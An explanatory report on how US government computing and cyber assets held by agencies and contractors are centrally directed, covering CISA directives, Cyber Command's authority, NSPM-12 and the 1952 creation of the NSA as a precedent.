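# Central Direction of Government Computing and Cyber Assets Held by Several Agencies and Contractors

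## Who holds government computers and what it means to direct them

Central direction of government computing means that one national authority gives binding orders about computers, networks and cyber units that other public bodies or their contractors hold. Governments need it because their departments, armed forces and intelligence services acquired computers and built networks separately. Nearly all of these bodies also hired companies to run equipment or rented capacity on equipment that companies own. In this report, a holder is the agency or contractor that owns or runs an asset, and a central authority is the official or committee with power to give orders to several holders. The United States is the best-documented example, and its President rewrote part of the rules in June 2026.

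### One flaw, four servers

In October 2026 the volunteers who maintain PHP, a programming language for websites, had to repair two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The security firm Wiz estimated that PHP runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Details leaked a day before the planned release of the fix, and governments and companies in several countries took sites offline. In the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, urged everyone to install the update. Five days later it ordered federal civilian agencies, meaning those outside the defence department and the intelligence community, to fix the flaws, and gave them from 26 to 29 October to do so, as MeriTalk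 reported in *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws*.

Suppose four servers run a vulnerable version of the same software. One hosts a civilian department's public website, and another is on a military network. The third is in an Energy Department laboratory that a contractor operates, and the fourth is in a commercial cloud where an agency rents an application.

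CISA's deadline covers the department's website but not the military network, which is the responsibility of the defence department and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace. The deadline applies to the Energy Department because it is a civilian agency, but the people who would install the update at the laboratory work for the contractor. If the laboratory also keeps classified machines, a different authority issues the orders for them. In the cloud, the company owns the server, and an agency that rents a finished application cannot replace the software underneath it. Each holder can repair its own server but cannot make the others repair theirs.

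This matters more because damage can spread beyond the system where it began. In 2025 CISA issued an emergency order about a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, because an intruder with administrator access to an agency's own server could go on to attack the cloud environment connected to it. That same summer, attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, against several owners. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that manages the nuclear stockpile, as Salem reported in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025). CPO Magazine also listed the National Institutes of Health, the Education Department, Florida's revenue department and Rhode Island's legislature as victims. CISA could order each of the federal bodies to act because they are all civilian, but it had no such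 power over the two state bodies.

### Owning, paying, administering and directing

An agency can control a computer in at least four ways. It may own the machine, which includes the right to sell or scrap it. It may pay for the machine, and so decide whether to fund a bigger one the next year or none at all. It may administer the machine by hiring staff, installing software and managing accounts. Or it may direct the machine's operation by deciding what tasks it runs each day. Operational control is the power to assign tasks to units or machines without owning, funding or administering them.

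The American military divides these powers over its cyber units. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, describes the arrangement. Cyber Command carries out its main missions through the Cyber Mission Force, which had 133 teams in April 2022 and plans for 14 more. The teams belong to Cyber Command's structure for operations but to the individual services for administration. An Army team, for example, belongs to a battalion that reports to a brigade, and parent organisations supply budget, staff, policy and training.

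| Asset | Owner | Who pays | Who administers it | Who directs its operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Mission Force team and its equipment | A military service | Mainly the service | The service | Cyber Command |
| Supercomputer in a contractor-run laboratory | The Energy Department | The department, with money from Congress | The contractor | The department sets programmes; the contractor runs the machine day to day |
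| Rented cloud application | The cloud company | The agency, through fees | The company | The agency chooses the work; the company controls the machine underneath |
| A department's own web server | The department | The department | Its staff or a contractor | The department |

A central authority that wants to direct an asset needs only the power in the last column. The model is attractive because nobody has to transfer property, budgets or staff. Its weakness is that the central authority still depends on whoever holds the other powers. For example, Cyber Command sets training standards for cyber forces, but each service does the training, and GAO found every service running its own course for cyber defence analysts. The Air Force replied that the joint standards did not fully meet the needs of the forces it keeps for itself. An order to replace old equipment likewise depends on the holder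 having money for new equipment.

### Four strengths of authority

Central power also varies in strength. The weakest form is coordination, in which the centre shares information and proposes common action, but holders may decline. After attacks on Cisco networking equipment in early 2026, the NSA (National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence and cryptography agency), CISA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued an alert and a guide to finding intruders. During the PHP episode, the French cybersecurity agency asked local governments to take down their websites, including that of the Paris police.

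Coordination is quick to start and needs little law, but its results are uneven. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair was 43 days, which is a long time to leave a web server exposed. Two CISA officials cited these figures, which come from the telecoms company Verizon, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The figures cover organisations in general and do not isolate the effect of the lack of a binding order.

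Standard setting goes further. The centre sets a requirement for a whole class of systems, and each holder works out how to meet it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes most of the security standards, and the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees their adoption by agencies. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code requires agencies to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm", which leaves a good deal to judgement. Standards can be as compulsory as orders, but they describe a condition that systems should be in, whereas an order typically specifies an action and a date.

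A binding direction is an order that a holder must carry out while keeping the asset. CISA's deadline for fixing the PHP flaws was one. It rested on a binding operational directive, a compulsory order under statute that tells agencies how to protect their systems, which CISA had issued in June 2026. Under that directive, agencies must repair a flaw within three days, and check for intruders, if it meets four conditions: the machine is open to the public internet, an attack can be automated, a successful attacker gains control of the system, and there is evidence of real attacks. The evidence on the last condition was mixed in October. MeriTalk reported that the security company CrowdStrike said on 23 October it had seen probing and failed attempts but no successful break-in. An agency free to decide might reasonably have waited for a quieter week, but the order removed that choice.

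Full command means that one commander assigns an asset's tasks and also controls its staff, training and budget. A military service has nearly this much control over the units it retains, such as the Air Force squadrons that run base communications. Cyber Command has less control over its mission teams, because it chooses their tasks but relies on the services to raise and train them. No American official below the President has full command over the computers of all agencies, and even the President needs Congress to pay for them.

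### Security orders and allocation orders

Binding directions differ in subject as well as in strength. A security order specifies how a holder must protect a system, for example by patching, monitoring or disconnecting it. An allocation order determines whose work runs on a machine and when.

Suppose an epidemic breaks out and the health department needs a laboratory supercomputer for a week, but physicists have booked it for the month. A security order would not help, because the machine has no security problem. Someone has to tell the laboratory to run the epidemic models first and tell the physicists to wait.

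Most existing powers to bind several agencies at once are powers to give security orders. The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction "for purposes of safeguarding" federal information and systems against a known or suspected threat. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets a similar limit for military, intelligence and classified systems. It allows an order to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation" of a system, but only to protect the system from a threat or reduce the threat, so the epidemic models fall outside it.

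Security powers and allocation powers are not perfectly separate. An order to disconnect a supercomputer stops everybody's work, so a security power can take computing time away from users, but it cannot give that time to someone else. Tasking a Cyber Mission Force team is the nearest military equivalent of an allocation order, though the scarce resource is skilled people rather than processor time, and this power stays within the defence department.

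### Three jurisdictions

American orders also apply only to institutions under the issuer's authority. The federal executive has three jurisdictions for this purpose: the defence department (the Department of War in recent presidential documents), the intelligence community, and the federal civilian agencies, which are all the rest. CISA issues security orders to the civilian agencies under policies that OMB sets. The other two jurisdictions have their own chief information officers and chains of responsibility, under the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence respectively.

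A second division, between national security systems and other systems, runs through all three. National security systems are government information systems that are classified or that serve intelligence, code-making, weapons, military command or other critical military and intelligence missions. Congress excluded them from CISA's directives. Civilian agencies have such systems too, so authority over a machine depends on what it does as well as which department holds it. A diplomat's classified terminal and the same department's public website can be subject to security orders from different bodies. Orders for national security systems come from a committee on which the defence department, the intelligence community, OMB and the NSA have seats, or in emergencies from the director of the NSA.

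This is why the American response to the PHP flaws included both advice and an order. The NSA warned that attackers would probably exploit the flaws and advised departments across the US government to patch immediately, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. CISA set a compulsory deadline, which applied only to the civilian agencies.

### Where contractors stand

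Contractors complicate each of these jurisdictions, and the same company can stand in more than one relation to the government.

Some contractors run machines that the government owns, as at most Energy Department laboratories. The contractor's employees have the passwords and know which software is installed where. The U.S. Code makes an agency responsible for protecting systems that a contractor uses or operates on its behalf, even if the agency's own staff have never touched them.

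Other contractors sell a service that runs on their own machines. CISA addressed its February 2026 emergency directive on the Cisco equipment to agencies, and clarified in a March update that it covered equipment "hosted by third parties on an agency's behalf". The government reached the companies themselves through FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal customers. On the evening of 25 February, FedRAMP emailed every provider in its marketplace a notice titled *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026). Providers had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install the updates and report back, a timetable the notice attributed to CISA. FedRAMP's power over providers comes from certification. It has made new rules on detecting and repairing flaws a condition of certification from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

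A company may also own machines that do no government work, such as its office network or a data centre that serves only private customers. Binding operational directives don't apply to these machines. Through a directive to agencies, CISA can only encourage the company to adopt similar practices. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA as saying that it "strongly encourages all partners" to do so. A cloud company might use the same engineers to run a government system, sell certified services and keep a large private data centre, and a federal security order would affect each differently.

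### How many holders there are

Even within one jurisdiction, the number of holders is large. GAO reported in September 2025 that the defence department had 434 organisations conducting cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian personnel and over 9,500 contractors. Cyber Command's structure included 81 of these organisations, with 14,542 personnel. The military services retained 330, with 45,442 personnel, or about three-quarters of the military and civilian total.

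Much of this workforce keeps networks running and has little to do with offensive operations. The Air Force accounted for 22,363 of the service-retained personnel, and 90 per cent of those were in communications squadrons. About two-thirds of the contractors worked in the organisations under Cyber Command. Contractors outnumbered government personnel by more than three to one in the 14 cybersecurity service providers outside the military services, which protect networks for bodies such as the Defense Logistics Agency.

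The count is probably low. The defence department had no ready list of its cyber organisations, so GAO sent a questionnaire to 134 of them and then identified 360 more. GAO left out special operations units whose numbers are classified and people who do cyber work in units with another main purpose, including those in more than 3,000 Navy positions aboard ships. It counted organisations and people, so its figures give little indication of how many machines they hold.

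Some of the division is deliberate. Federal law requires each service to organise, train and equip its own forces, and service officials told GAO that they had set up parallel support offices to meet each service's needs. GAO accepted that overlap can be appropriate but asked the department to study whether the 23 cybersecurity service providers could merge some of their work. The department agreed and promised GAO an assessment by 30 September 2026.

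## Deciding how much power the centre needs: the creation of the NSA in 1952

The overlap that GAO found among military cyber organisations has a precedent in radio. During the Second World War the US Army and Navy each ran an organisation for communications intelligence (COMINT in the documents of the time), the work of intercepting other countries' messages, breaking their codes and extracting useful information. After the war the government first appointed a coordinator who could not give orders, and then created an agency that could give only a few orders. In 1952 it set up the NSA, whose director could give binding directions to listening stations that the services still owned and staffed. Because the services kept the stations throughout while the centre's powers changed, the case is useful for judging how much power a central authority needs.

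### Coordination by consent

From 1946 the Army and Navy divided their work under a Joint Operating Plan. *The Quest for Cryptologic Centralization and the Establishment of NSA* (Burns, 2005) describes the Coordinator of Joint Operations as the chairman of a set of committees. He could not direct either service, and the services never agreed on which tasks were joint or how many people each should contribute. Above him was the United States Communications Intelligence Board, where the services sat with the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The National Security Council (1950), the President's senior committee on security policy, charged the board with "authoritative coordination" of the work, but the members had to agree unanimously, so any one could block a decision.

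The Air Force became a separate service in 1947 and began to build a third organisation. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, worried about the cost and asked six officers under Rear Admiral Earl Stone whether to merge all three. They disagreed. The Army wanted one agency to do the central code-breaking, because foreign codes were getting harder and work on one could help with another. It pointed to wartime Germany, where several independent services had duplicated each other's work. The Navy and Air Force replied that each service needed to be flexible and make decisions quickly in war.

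Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, largely took the Army's side and on 20 May 1949 ordered the creation of the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA). According to Howe's *The Early History of NSA*, the Air Force's chief of staff had dropped his opposition after being assured that each service could keep its own agency for its particular needs.

### Why AFSA could not make the services comply

Johnson meant AFSA to run all communications intelligence and code protection for the defence department, except for whatever the services did themselves. The Army and Navy gave up real power by handing over their code-breaking centres in the Washington area, with the staff and machines. They kept more control over the stations that intercepted messages. AFSA could assign tasks to fixed stations, but the services would staff and administer them. Mobile stations, which supported commanders in the field,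 stayed wholly under the services.

Nobody had defined "mobile", so a service could put a station out of AFSA's reach by calling it mobile. The Air Force did this with all its stations, and by 1952 AFSA had no authority over any of them, although the two had agreed in 1950 to share the assignment of tasks. The Army let AFSA give work to its mobile stations, but except in emergencies the instructions had to pass through headquarters in the United States and in the field, which delayed reports. The Navy caused no such difficulty. It had foreseen the problem, and Stone had asked for the distinction between mobile and other stations to be removed before Johnson signed the charter. When Stone became AFSA's first director, he controlled fewer intercept positions than the coordinator had under the 1946 plan.

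The services also controlled AFSA from above. Johnson had placed it under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, with a council to advise it. Within months the Joint Chiefs gave the council power to set AFSA's policies and operating plans. The council had nine members from the services and the director as chairman, and it could act on substantive matters only by unanimous vote. A service that disliked an instruction could therefore stop the council from backing it. Appealing to the Joint Chiefs rarely helped because, Howe explains, they normally sent technical questions back to the council for a recommendation.

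Stone tried to settle the matter in September 1950 by proposing that AFSA direct the processing of messages in the field as well as in Washington. The Navy, which had opposed the merger, now supported him because it had given up its own code-breaking centre and needed AFSA to work. The Army, which had argued for a single agency two years earlier, joined the Air Force in rejecting the proposal, and Stone withdrew it, although AFSA remained responsible for the results.

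### What the Korean War revealed

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, AFSA had no Korean linguists, no Korean dictionaries and nobody analysing North Korean radio traffic. This is weak evidence that AFSA's structure had failed, although critics took it as proof. The departments that used the intelligence had ranked Korea fifteenth in a secondary list of sixteen subjects, and Burns attributes AFSA's lack of effort to how little they had asked for. A director with full power over every station would probably also have pointed them at the Soviet Union and China.

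Disappointment with the later results is also hard to interpret. Senior commanders had read German and Japanese messages in the previous war and expected the same again. They concluded that AFSA was failing, which the NSA's short history of the affair calls erroneous. North Korea also adopted more sophisticated codes in the autumn of 1951, which no reorganisation in Washington could have prevented.

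Duplication is better evidence. In March 1951 Stone sent two senior officials to the Far East, and they reported that AFSA, the Army and the Air Force were all working on the same North Korean material. They recommended that the Army and Air Force divide the work, particularly on some Soviet and Chinese targets. The duplication continued until March 1952. Everyone concerned had known about it for almost a year, during a war in which linguists and stations were scarce, but AFSA had no means of imposing a division.

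### The services' case

The services had good reasons for keeping stations of their own. An infantry commander needs to know within minutes that an attack is coming, and a report sent to Washington for analysis may come back too late. In Korea the Army placed small teams near the front to listen to enemy voice radio, with seven in place by the end of October 1951 and ten by the following June. An unpublished NSA review of 1953, which Burns quotes, credited their warnings with saving many lives. This is strong evidence for the services' case because it comes from the central agency that had replaced AFSA.

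The Army and Navy also had different needs. Much of the Army's battlefield intelligence came from simple codes that soldiers could break on the spot, whereas naval codes required a large technical centre. Both services had already given up organisations that had taken years to build. Despite the quarrel over authority, analysts in AFSA and the services freely exchanged translations and technical details and spent time in each other's offices.

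These arguments support local control of teams that serve a local commander. They give much weaker support to the Air Force's decision to call every station mobile, or to its plan to build a central processing site in Texas, thousands of miles from any front.

### The Brownell Committee

General Walter Bedell Smith, the Director of Central Intelligence, took the complaints to the National Security Council on 10 December 1951. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023) quotes him as writing that control and coordination of communications intelligence "had proved ineffective". Three days later President Truman ordered an inquiry, and by the end of the month George Brownell, a New York lawyer, had been put in charge of a committee. Its three other members came from the State Department, the CIA and the defence secretary's office.

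The committee worked for six months on CIA premises. According to the NSA, it studied documents, took testimony from AFSA and the services, and consulted experts. The Joint Chiefs had no representative on the committee, although AFSA answered to them. The committee's staff came entirely from the CIA and the State Department, which had both wanted for years to loosen the military's control over this work. The Joint Chiefs protested in February 1952 and planned their own review but never carried it out.

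Brownell reported on 13 June 1952. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the inquiry, the main findings were that the Army, Navy, Air Force and AFSA were duplicating work in many areas, and that the board above them lacked the authority to stop it. The committee thought the merger of 1949 had simply added a fourth agency to the existing three. AFSA's director spent much of his time on "cajolery, negotiation, and compromise", and could appeal only to the services that were resisting him.

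Some of the findings had little to do with power over the services. Directors rotated every two years, and witnesses agreed that a new one needed a year to learn the job. Extracts that the NSA has declassified also describe high staff turnover and civilians who expected less experienced officers to get the senior posts. Apparently only ten or fifteen first-rate code-breakers remained at AFSA's main site, and stronger orders to the services would not have brought back those who had left.

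The inquiry's fairness is open to question because of who ran it. Lieutenant General Charles Cabell of the Air Force complained afterwards that the committee had overlooked AFSA's progress, and that the CIA and the State Department had never properly used the existing channels to ask for what they wanted. Major General Ralph Canine, Stone's successor at AFSA, however, found the report "fair and essentially accurate". He wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of the Armed Forces Security Agency* that its proposals would for the first time make the director's authority "commensurate with his responsibilities". Canine stood to gain that authority, but he was also a career soldier endorsing a plan that the Joint Chiefs feared. The facts about relabelled stations and unanimous votes do not depend on the committee's sympathies.

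### The orders of October and November 1952

Truman adopted most of the recommendations in a secret memorandum to the secretaries of state and defence on 24 October 1952. The text is in the National Security Council's *ICRC Classification Review of 1952 Truman Memorandum on Communications Intelligence Activities* (1975), a file about whether to release it. Truman began by calling communications intelligence "a national responsibility". In practice, this meant that the stations served every department with a legitimate need, including civilian ones, and that no service could reserve its own stations for itself.

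On the same day, the National Security Council (1952) turned the memorandum into a directive, National Security Council Intelligence Directive (NSCID) No. 9 Revised. The directive put "all COMINT collection and production resources of the United States" under the NSA director's "operational and technical control". It did not define technical control, but the Navy had earlier used the term for the professional guidance a unit needs to do its main job.

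The director would normally send instructions through the service chiefs, but he could also assign tasks directly to any operating unit capable of carrying them out. His instructions were mandatory, "subject only to appeal to the Secretary of Defense" by the head of the service or agency concerned, so a station commander could no longer wait for his own headquarters to agree.

On 4 November Robert Lovett, by then defence secretary, put the change into effect with a two-page order, the Department of Defense's *Interim Implementation of NSCID No. 9 Revised* (1952). He renamed AFSA the National Security Agency and let it keep its staff, money, equipment and buildings. He also required officials to tell him at once of any order within the department that conflicted with the new directive, so that old service instructions could not stay in force unnoticed.

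| | AFSA, 1949–1952 | NSA, from November 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's superior | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Defence secretary |
| Body that sets policy | Council of the services, by unanimous vote | Board of military and civilian agencies, by majority vote on NSA matters |
| Tasks of fixed stations | AFSA, under rules that each service laid down | NSA director |
| Tasks of stations that support field commanders | The services | NSA director, who delegates control when commanders need it |
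| Route of instructions | Often through service headquarters | Through service chiefs or straight to the unit |
| Director's term | Two years | At least four years |
| Staff and upkeep of stations | The services | The services, unless the director finds it necessary to step in |

The new board had ten votes. The State Department and the CIA had two each and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had one, which balanced the five held by the defence secretary's representative, the NSA and the three services. Departments that used the intelligence could also send representatives to the NSA offices that made the final plans for interception and code-breaking. This addressed an old complaint from the State Department and the CIA, which in 1949 had accepted the idea of a central office for distributing intelligence but refused to let the military run it.

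### Which powers were enough

The NSA began with AFSA's resources but differed in its director's powers and in who could obstruct him. Perhaps the most important change was to the stations that supported field commanders. AFSA's charter exempted these stations as a class and let each service decide which ones qualified. From 1952 they came under the director like all the others. He had to delegate control of them where commanders needed close support, but only "during such periods and for such tasks" as he determined. Close support had been the services' best argument for controlling stations, and they kept control where it applied, but they could no longer decide for themselves where that was.

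Canine stated the principle behind this when he objected to unanimous voting on the board. On matters of common interest, he wrote, "the burden of obtaining exception should rest on the minority". AFSA had needed the services' consent before it could act, whereas the NSA could act first, and a service that objected had to take its case to the defence secretary. Canine did not win the whole argument, because the board still needed unanimity to bind departments on matters outside the NSA's jurisdiction.

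The director did not own the stations or, in general, command the services' personnel. He could determine what equipment and support the stations required, but could only recommend what each department should supply. He could, however, demand information from any unit and inspect any unit for compliance with his security rules. He could also take whatever administrative control he thought necessary for his mission, which probably gave him more influence even if he never used that power.

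The services lost considerable control. They still recruited, trained and housed their people, but an outsider could now set those people's daily tasks and bypass the military chain of command. The Joint Chiefs lost their place in the chain. A service that wanted a station for its own purposes had to persuade the director that it was needed.

It is less certain how well the new system worked. Burns calls the unification a "partial and limited success", since the same agencies remained involved and the clause on close support left room for further disputes. Howe is more favourable and sees a long-term trend towards putting results ahead of the services' prerogatives. Both men wrote as NSA historians, and neither measures whether the intelligence improved after 1952. The case is therefore better evidence of why the weaker arrangements failed than of how much the stronger one achieved.

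The 1952 case suggests that a government relying on coordination should worry if holders keep duplicating work after everyone has recognised the duplication, or if they can escape an instruction by renaming the asset. It should also worry if the central official responsible for the outcome spends his days asking for consent. Poor results are ambiguous because, as Korea showed, they can come from bad priorities or a harder problem.

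### Where the comparison with computers is weak

The 1952 arrangement is a closer precedent for allocation orders than for security orders. The NSA's director issued security rules, but his main power was to decide which foreign transmitters a station listened to and for how long, which resembles deciding whose work runs on a supercomputer.

The conditions that made this power workable are much rarer in computing. Interception had one product, which the drafters defined narrowly by excluding censorship and finished intelligence reports. It also had one community of experts, many of whom had worked together during the war, who could judge whether a station was suited to a task and how valuable its messages were. Central work brought a technical gain too, because the Soviet Union controlled its codes centrally and American officials expected a combined attack on them to do better than separate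 ones. Computer security has some of these features, since the same specialists can advise on a flaw wherever it appears, but the work that the machines do has almost none of them.

Truman's problem also involved only three services and AFSA, all inside one department, so the defence secretary could settle most of it with a short order. Government computers today have far more holders, and the civilian departments among them share no superior with the armed forces except the President. Secrecy also made the change easier. Truman acted by memorandum, without a public debate over the NSA's powers, and his successors kept the text classified for decades. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s, linked such secrecy to later abuses by the intelligence agencies.

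The hardest difference is that a director of computing would have to choose between purposes that have no common measure of value. When Canine moved a station from one target to another, he was comparing two sources of the same kind of intelligence, and the departments that used it took part in the discussion. An official who takes a supercomputer away from climate researchers and gives it to weapons designers has to judge which work matters more, and he cannot settle that with expertise in computers.

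## The legal basis for binding orders

Truman gave the NSA's director his powers in a secret memorandum, without asking Congress for a law. Today, the legal basis for orders about government computers depends on the type of system. CISA's orders to civilian agencies rest on an Act of Congress, while Cyber Command's orders to military networks rest on a decision by the defence secretary. Orders about national security systems rest mainly on NSPM-12, a presidential memorandum that Donald Trump signed on 12 June 2026.

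A power's legal basis affects how long it is likely to last. Only Congress can repeal CISA's authority, but a defence secretary or a President can withdraw powers that a predecessor granted. NSPM-12, for example, rescinded two directives that earlier presidents had issued on the same subject.

| Who gives the order | Instrument | Who must comply | What it can cover | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
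| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Binding operational directive | Federal civilian agencies | Protection of systems other than national security systems | Title 44, section 3553(b) |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Emergency directive | Federal civilian agencies | Response to a substantial threat to those systems | Title 44, section 3553(h) |
| Cyber Command, through its Cyber Defense Command | Order under directive authority | Every part of the defence network | Running, securing and defending the network | Defence secretary's decision of 2014 |
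| Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) | CNSS directive | Agencies that own or run national security systems | Standing rules, and action against a particular threat | NSPM-12, section 3 |
| Director of the NSA, as National Manager | Emergency directive | Agencies that own or run national security systems | Urgent action against a substantial threat | NSPM-12, section 5 |

### Civilian agencies

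Congress passed the current law for civilian agencies in 2014. The U.S. Code authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue directives, and lets OMB revise or repeal any that depart from its policies. Section 3554 of Title 44 makes the head of each agency responsible for complying. CISA, though part of one department, can therefore require another, such as the Treasury, to patch its servers by a given date.

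The secretary can issue an emergency directive only in response to a substantial threat that is known or reasonably suspected. Congress requires the secretary to state the directive's reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible, and keep it in force for the shortest practicable time. The secretary must immediately notify OMB and the head of the affected agency.

The law lets the centre act directly on a holder's systems in two situations. Since 2021, CISA has been able to hunt for intruders in a civilian agency's networks without its permission or advance notice. If a threat is imminent and a directive would probably work too slowly, the secretary can also authorise using the government's intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect an agency's systems. The secretary must make this decision personally, tell OMB and the agency beforehand, and inform Congress within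 seven days.

Besides national security systems, the law excludes other defence and intelligence systems from all these powers if their compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission of the department or agency concerned. OMB's policy powers over those systems pass to the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An Army payroll system, for example, is usually not a national security system, because the definition leaves out routine business applications unless they meet one of its other tests. CISA still cannot give orders about it, however, if its loss would cripple the department. Read literally, the law gives CISA power over minor defence systems that fall into neither category, but CISA addresses its directives to civilian agencies.

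The one power OMB kept over national security systems was to oversee whether agencies comply with the law. That power became useful in 2026, when the White House wanted someone to supervise the classified systems of civilian departments.

### Defence networks

The defence department used to let each of its parts decide how to protect its own share of the network. *What Is DACO Anyway?* (2024), an article by JFHQ-DODIN, the joint headquarters that then directed the network's defence, calls this a "best-effort model". Each organisation did what it could with its own resources and followed its own priorities. In 2011 General Robert Kehler, whose Strategic Command was then responsible for military cyber operations, concluded that he could not direct security across the whole department.

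In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, created directive authority for cyberspace operations, a standing power to give binding orders to every part of the defence network. The joint headquarters received this authority by delegation in January 2015, and the services' cyber commands did in 2016. It moved to Cyber Command in 2018, when Cyber Command became a full combatant command. On 28 May 2025 the defence secretary raised the headquarters' status and renamed it the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. According to the command's history, its commander also runs the Defense Information Systems Agency, so the same officer gives the orders and heads one of the agencies that must carry them out.

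Hagel needed no new statute because every recipient of the orders already answered to him, including the defence agencies, many of which had never worked under a military commander. Congress later provided for the headquarters' new status in the defence act for 2025, and notes to the U.S. Code include a requirement to notify defence agencies that the headquarters leads the operation, security and defence of the network.

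The command applies its authority across 45 areas of operations, including the combatant commands, the services and the defence agencies. Its orders leave the ordinary chain of command in place. It can tell a naval headquarters to close a vulnerable connection, but it does not gain control of the fleet. Its authority is somewhat wider in subject matter than CISA's because it also covers keeping the network available. JFHQ-DODIN claimed that commanders could also use this authority for aims outside cyberspace that depend heavily on the network. This is the headquarters' own view of its power, and the article gives no example of an order that a holder resisted.

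Money remains a constraint. The U.S. Code gives Cyber Command's commander control over spending on forces assigned directly to the command, but the services fund the cyber units they retain. A service may therefore have to pay for an expensive repair from its own budget.

### National security systems before 2026

President George H. W. Bush set up the older arrangement in July 1990 with National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems*. The directive created the committee that later became CNSS. It had 21 voting representatives, from bodies including the Treasury, the Marine Corps and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and an assistant secretary of defence chaired it. The committee wrote policies, instructions and standards, and agency heads had to ensure that their staff implemented them.

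Bush also made the NSA's director the National Manager, a technical overseer who answered to the defence secretary. The National Manager could look for weaknesses in national security systems, but could examine another agency's facilities only with the approval of that agency's head. He had no express power to order a particular repair.

President Biden added that power in January 2022 through National Security Memorandum 8 (NSM-8), *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community Systems*. NSM-8 let the National Manager issue emergency directives and binding operational directives, in terms very close to those Congress had used for civilian agencies. The National Manager had to coordinate binding operational directives with the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence for systems in their jurisdictions. The NSA and the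 Department of Homeland Security also had to exchange their directives. Each had seven days to tell the President's national security adviser whether it would adopt the other's requirements, so a flaw found in classified systems would prompt a decision about civilian ones.

### What NSPM-12 changed

The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (NSPM-12, 2026) rescinded both directives. It gave a much smaller CNSS the authority to issue standing orders and left emergency orders to the National Manager.

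| | NSD-42 (1990) | NSM-8 (2022), a supplement to NSD-42 | NSPM-12 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 21 voting representatives | No change | Four members |
| Chair | An assistant secretary of defence | No change | A member of the National Security Council staff |
| Standing orders | Committee policies and instructions | Also binding operational directives from the National Manager | CNSS directives |
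| Emergency orders | No express power | National Manager | National Manager |
| Examining another agency's systems | Agency head must approve access to facilities | Access to logs and inventories on agreed terms | National Manager must first advise the agency's chief information officer |

The four members are the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA. Each acts through a deputy or a chief information officer. Eight other officials, including the Attorney General and the heads of the CIA and CISA, may recommend advisers. The State, Treasury and Energy departments lost the votes they had in 1990, although diplomats depend on classified networks and the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear weapons. These three departments can attend a separate policy committee if its chair invites them. CNSS may also add advisers.

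By 2013, CNSS already described its directives for national security systems as binding on all departments and agencies, but NSPM-12 explicitly requires compliance and lets CNSS order action on a particular system because of a particular threat. It also makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's security standards the minimum for national security systems unless CNSS decides otherwise, so a vendor that already meets the civilian standard has a known starting point.

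The memorandum has a firmer legal basis than the President's general authority over his subordinates. It cites section 3557 of Title 44, in which Congress made agency heads responsible for following the national security system standards issued as the President directs. It also cites a statute that lets a President delegate his functions.

NSPM-12, like NSM-8, extends the ordinary definition of national security systems to include the vital defence and intelligence systems that Congress had put outside CISA's reach. The crippling payroll failure would therefore be a matter for CNSS. A critical military server can also come under orders from CNSS, the National Manager and the Cyber Defense Command, and NSPM-12 has no rule for deciding whose orders prevail. A conflict is less likely than it sounds, because one officer has traditionally led both the NSA and Cyber Command.

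The White House made OMB responsible for checking civilian departments' compliance and allowed the NSA to lend it staff. This helps because OMB has authority over those departments but few people who know classified systems, while the NSA has the experts but lacks that authority. Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief of the Department of Homeland Security who now works for the technology company Knox, welcomed the change. He said in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* that the old model "had too many seams", which sometimes slowed work. Agency heads still bear final responsibility for risk in their own systems.

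Coordination between the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security is less firmly established than before. NSPM-12 permits the National Manager to work with CISA, but the seven-day procedure ended with NSM-8.

### A committee or a single official

The best argument for having a committee issue standing orders is that its members have power over those who hold the assets. The NSA's director cannot discipline a civilian department's chief information officer or change the department's budget request. OMB has some power over both, and the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence can put pressure on the bodies beneath them. NSPM-12 relies on this power when it directs CNSS to hold owners to account through its members' existing authorities.

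A committee may also know more about what an order would interrupt. A patch that requires a restart is trivial on an office computer but serious on one that warns of missile launches. Standing rules apply for years to many kinds of system, so an error in them can do a lot of damage, and there is usually time to debate them for a few weeks.

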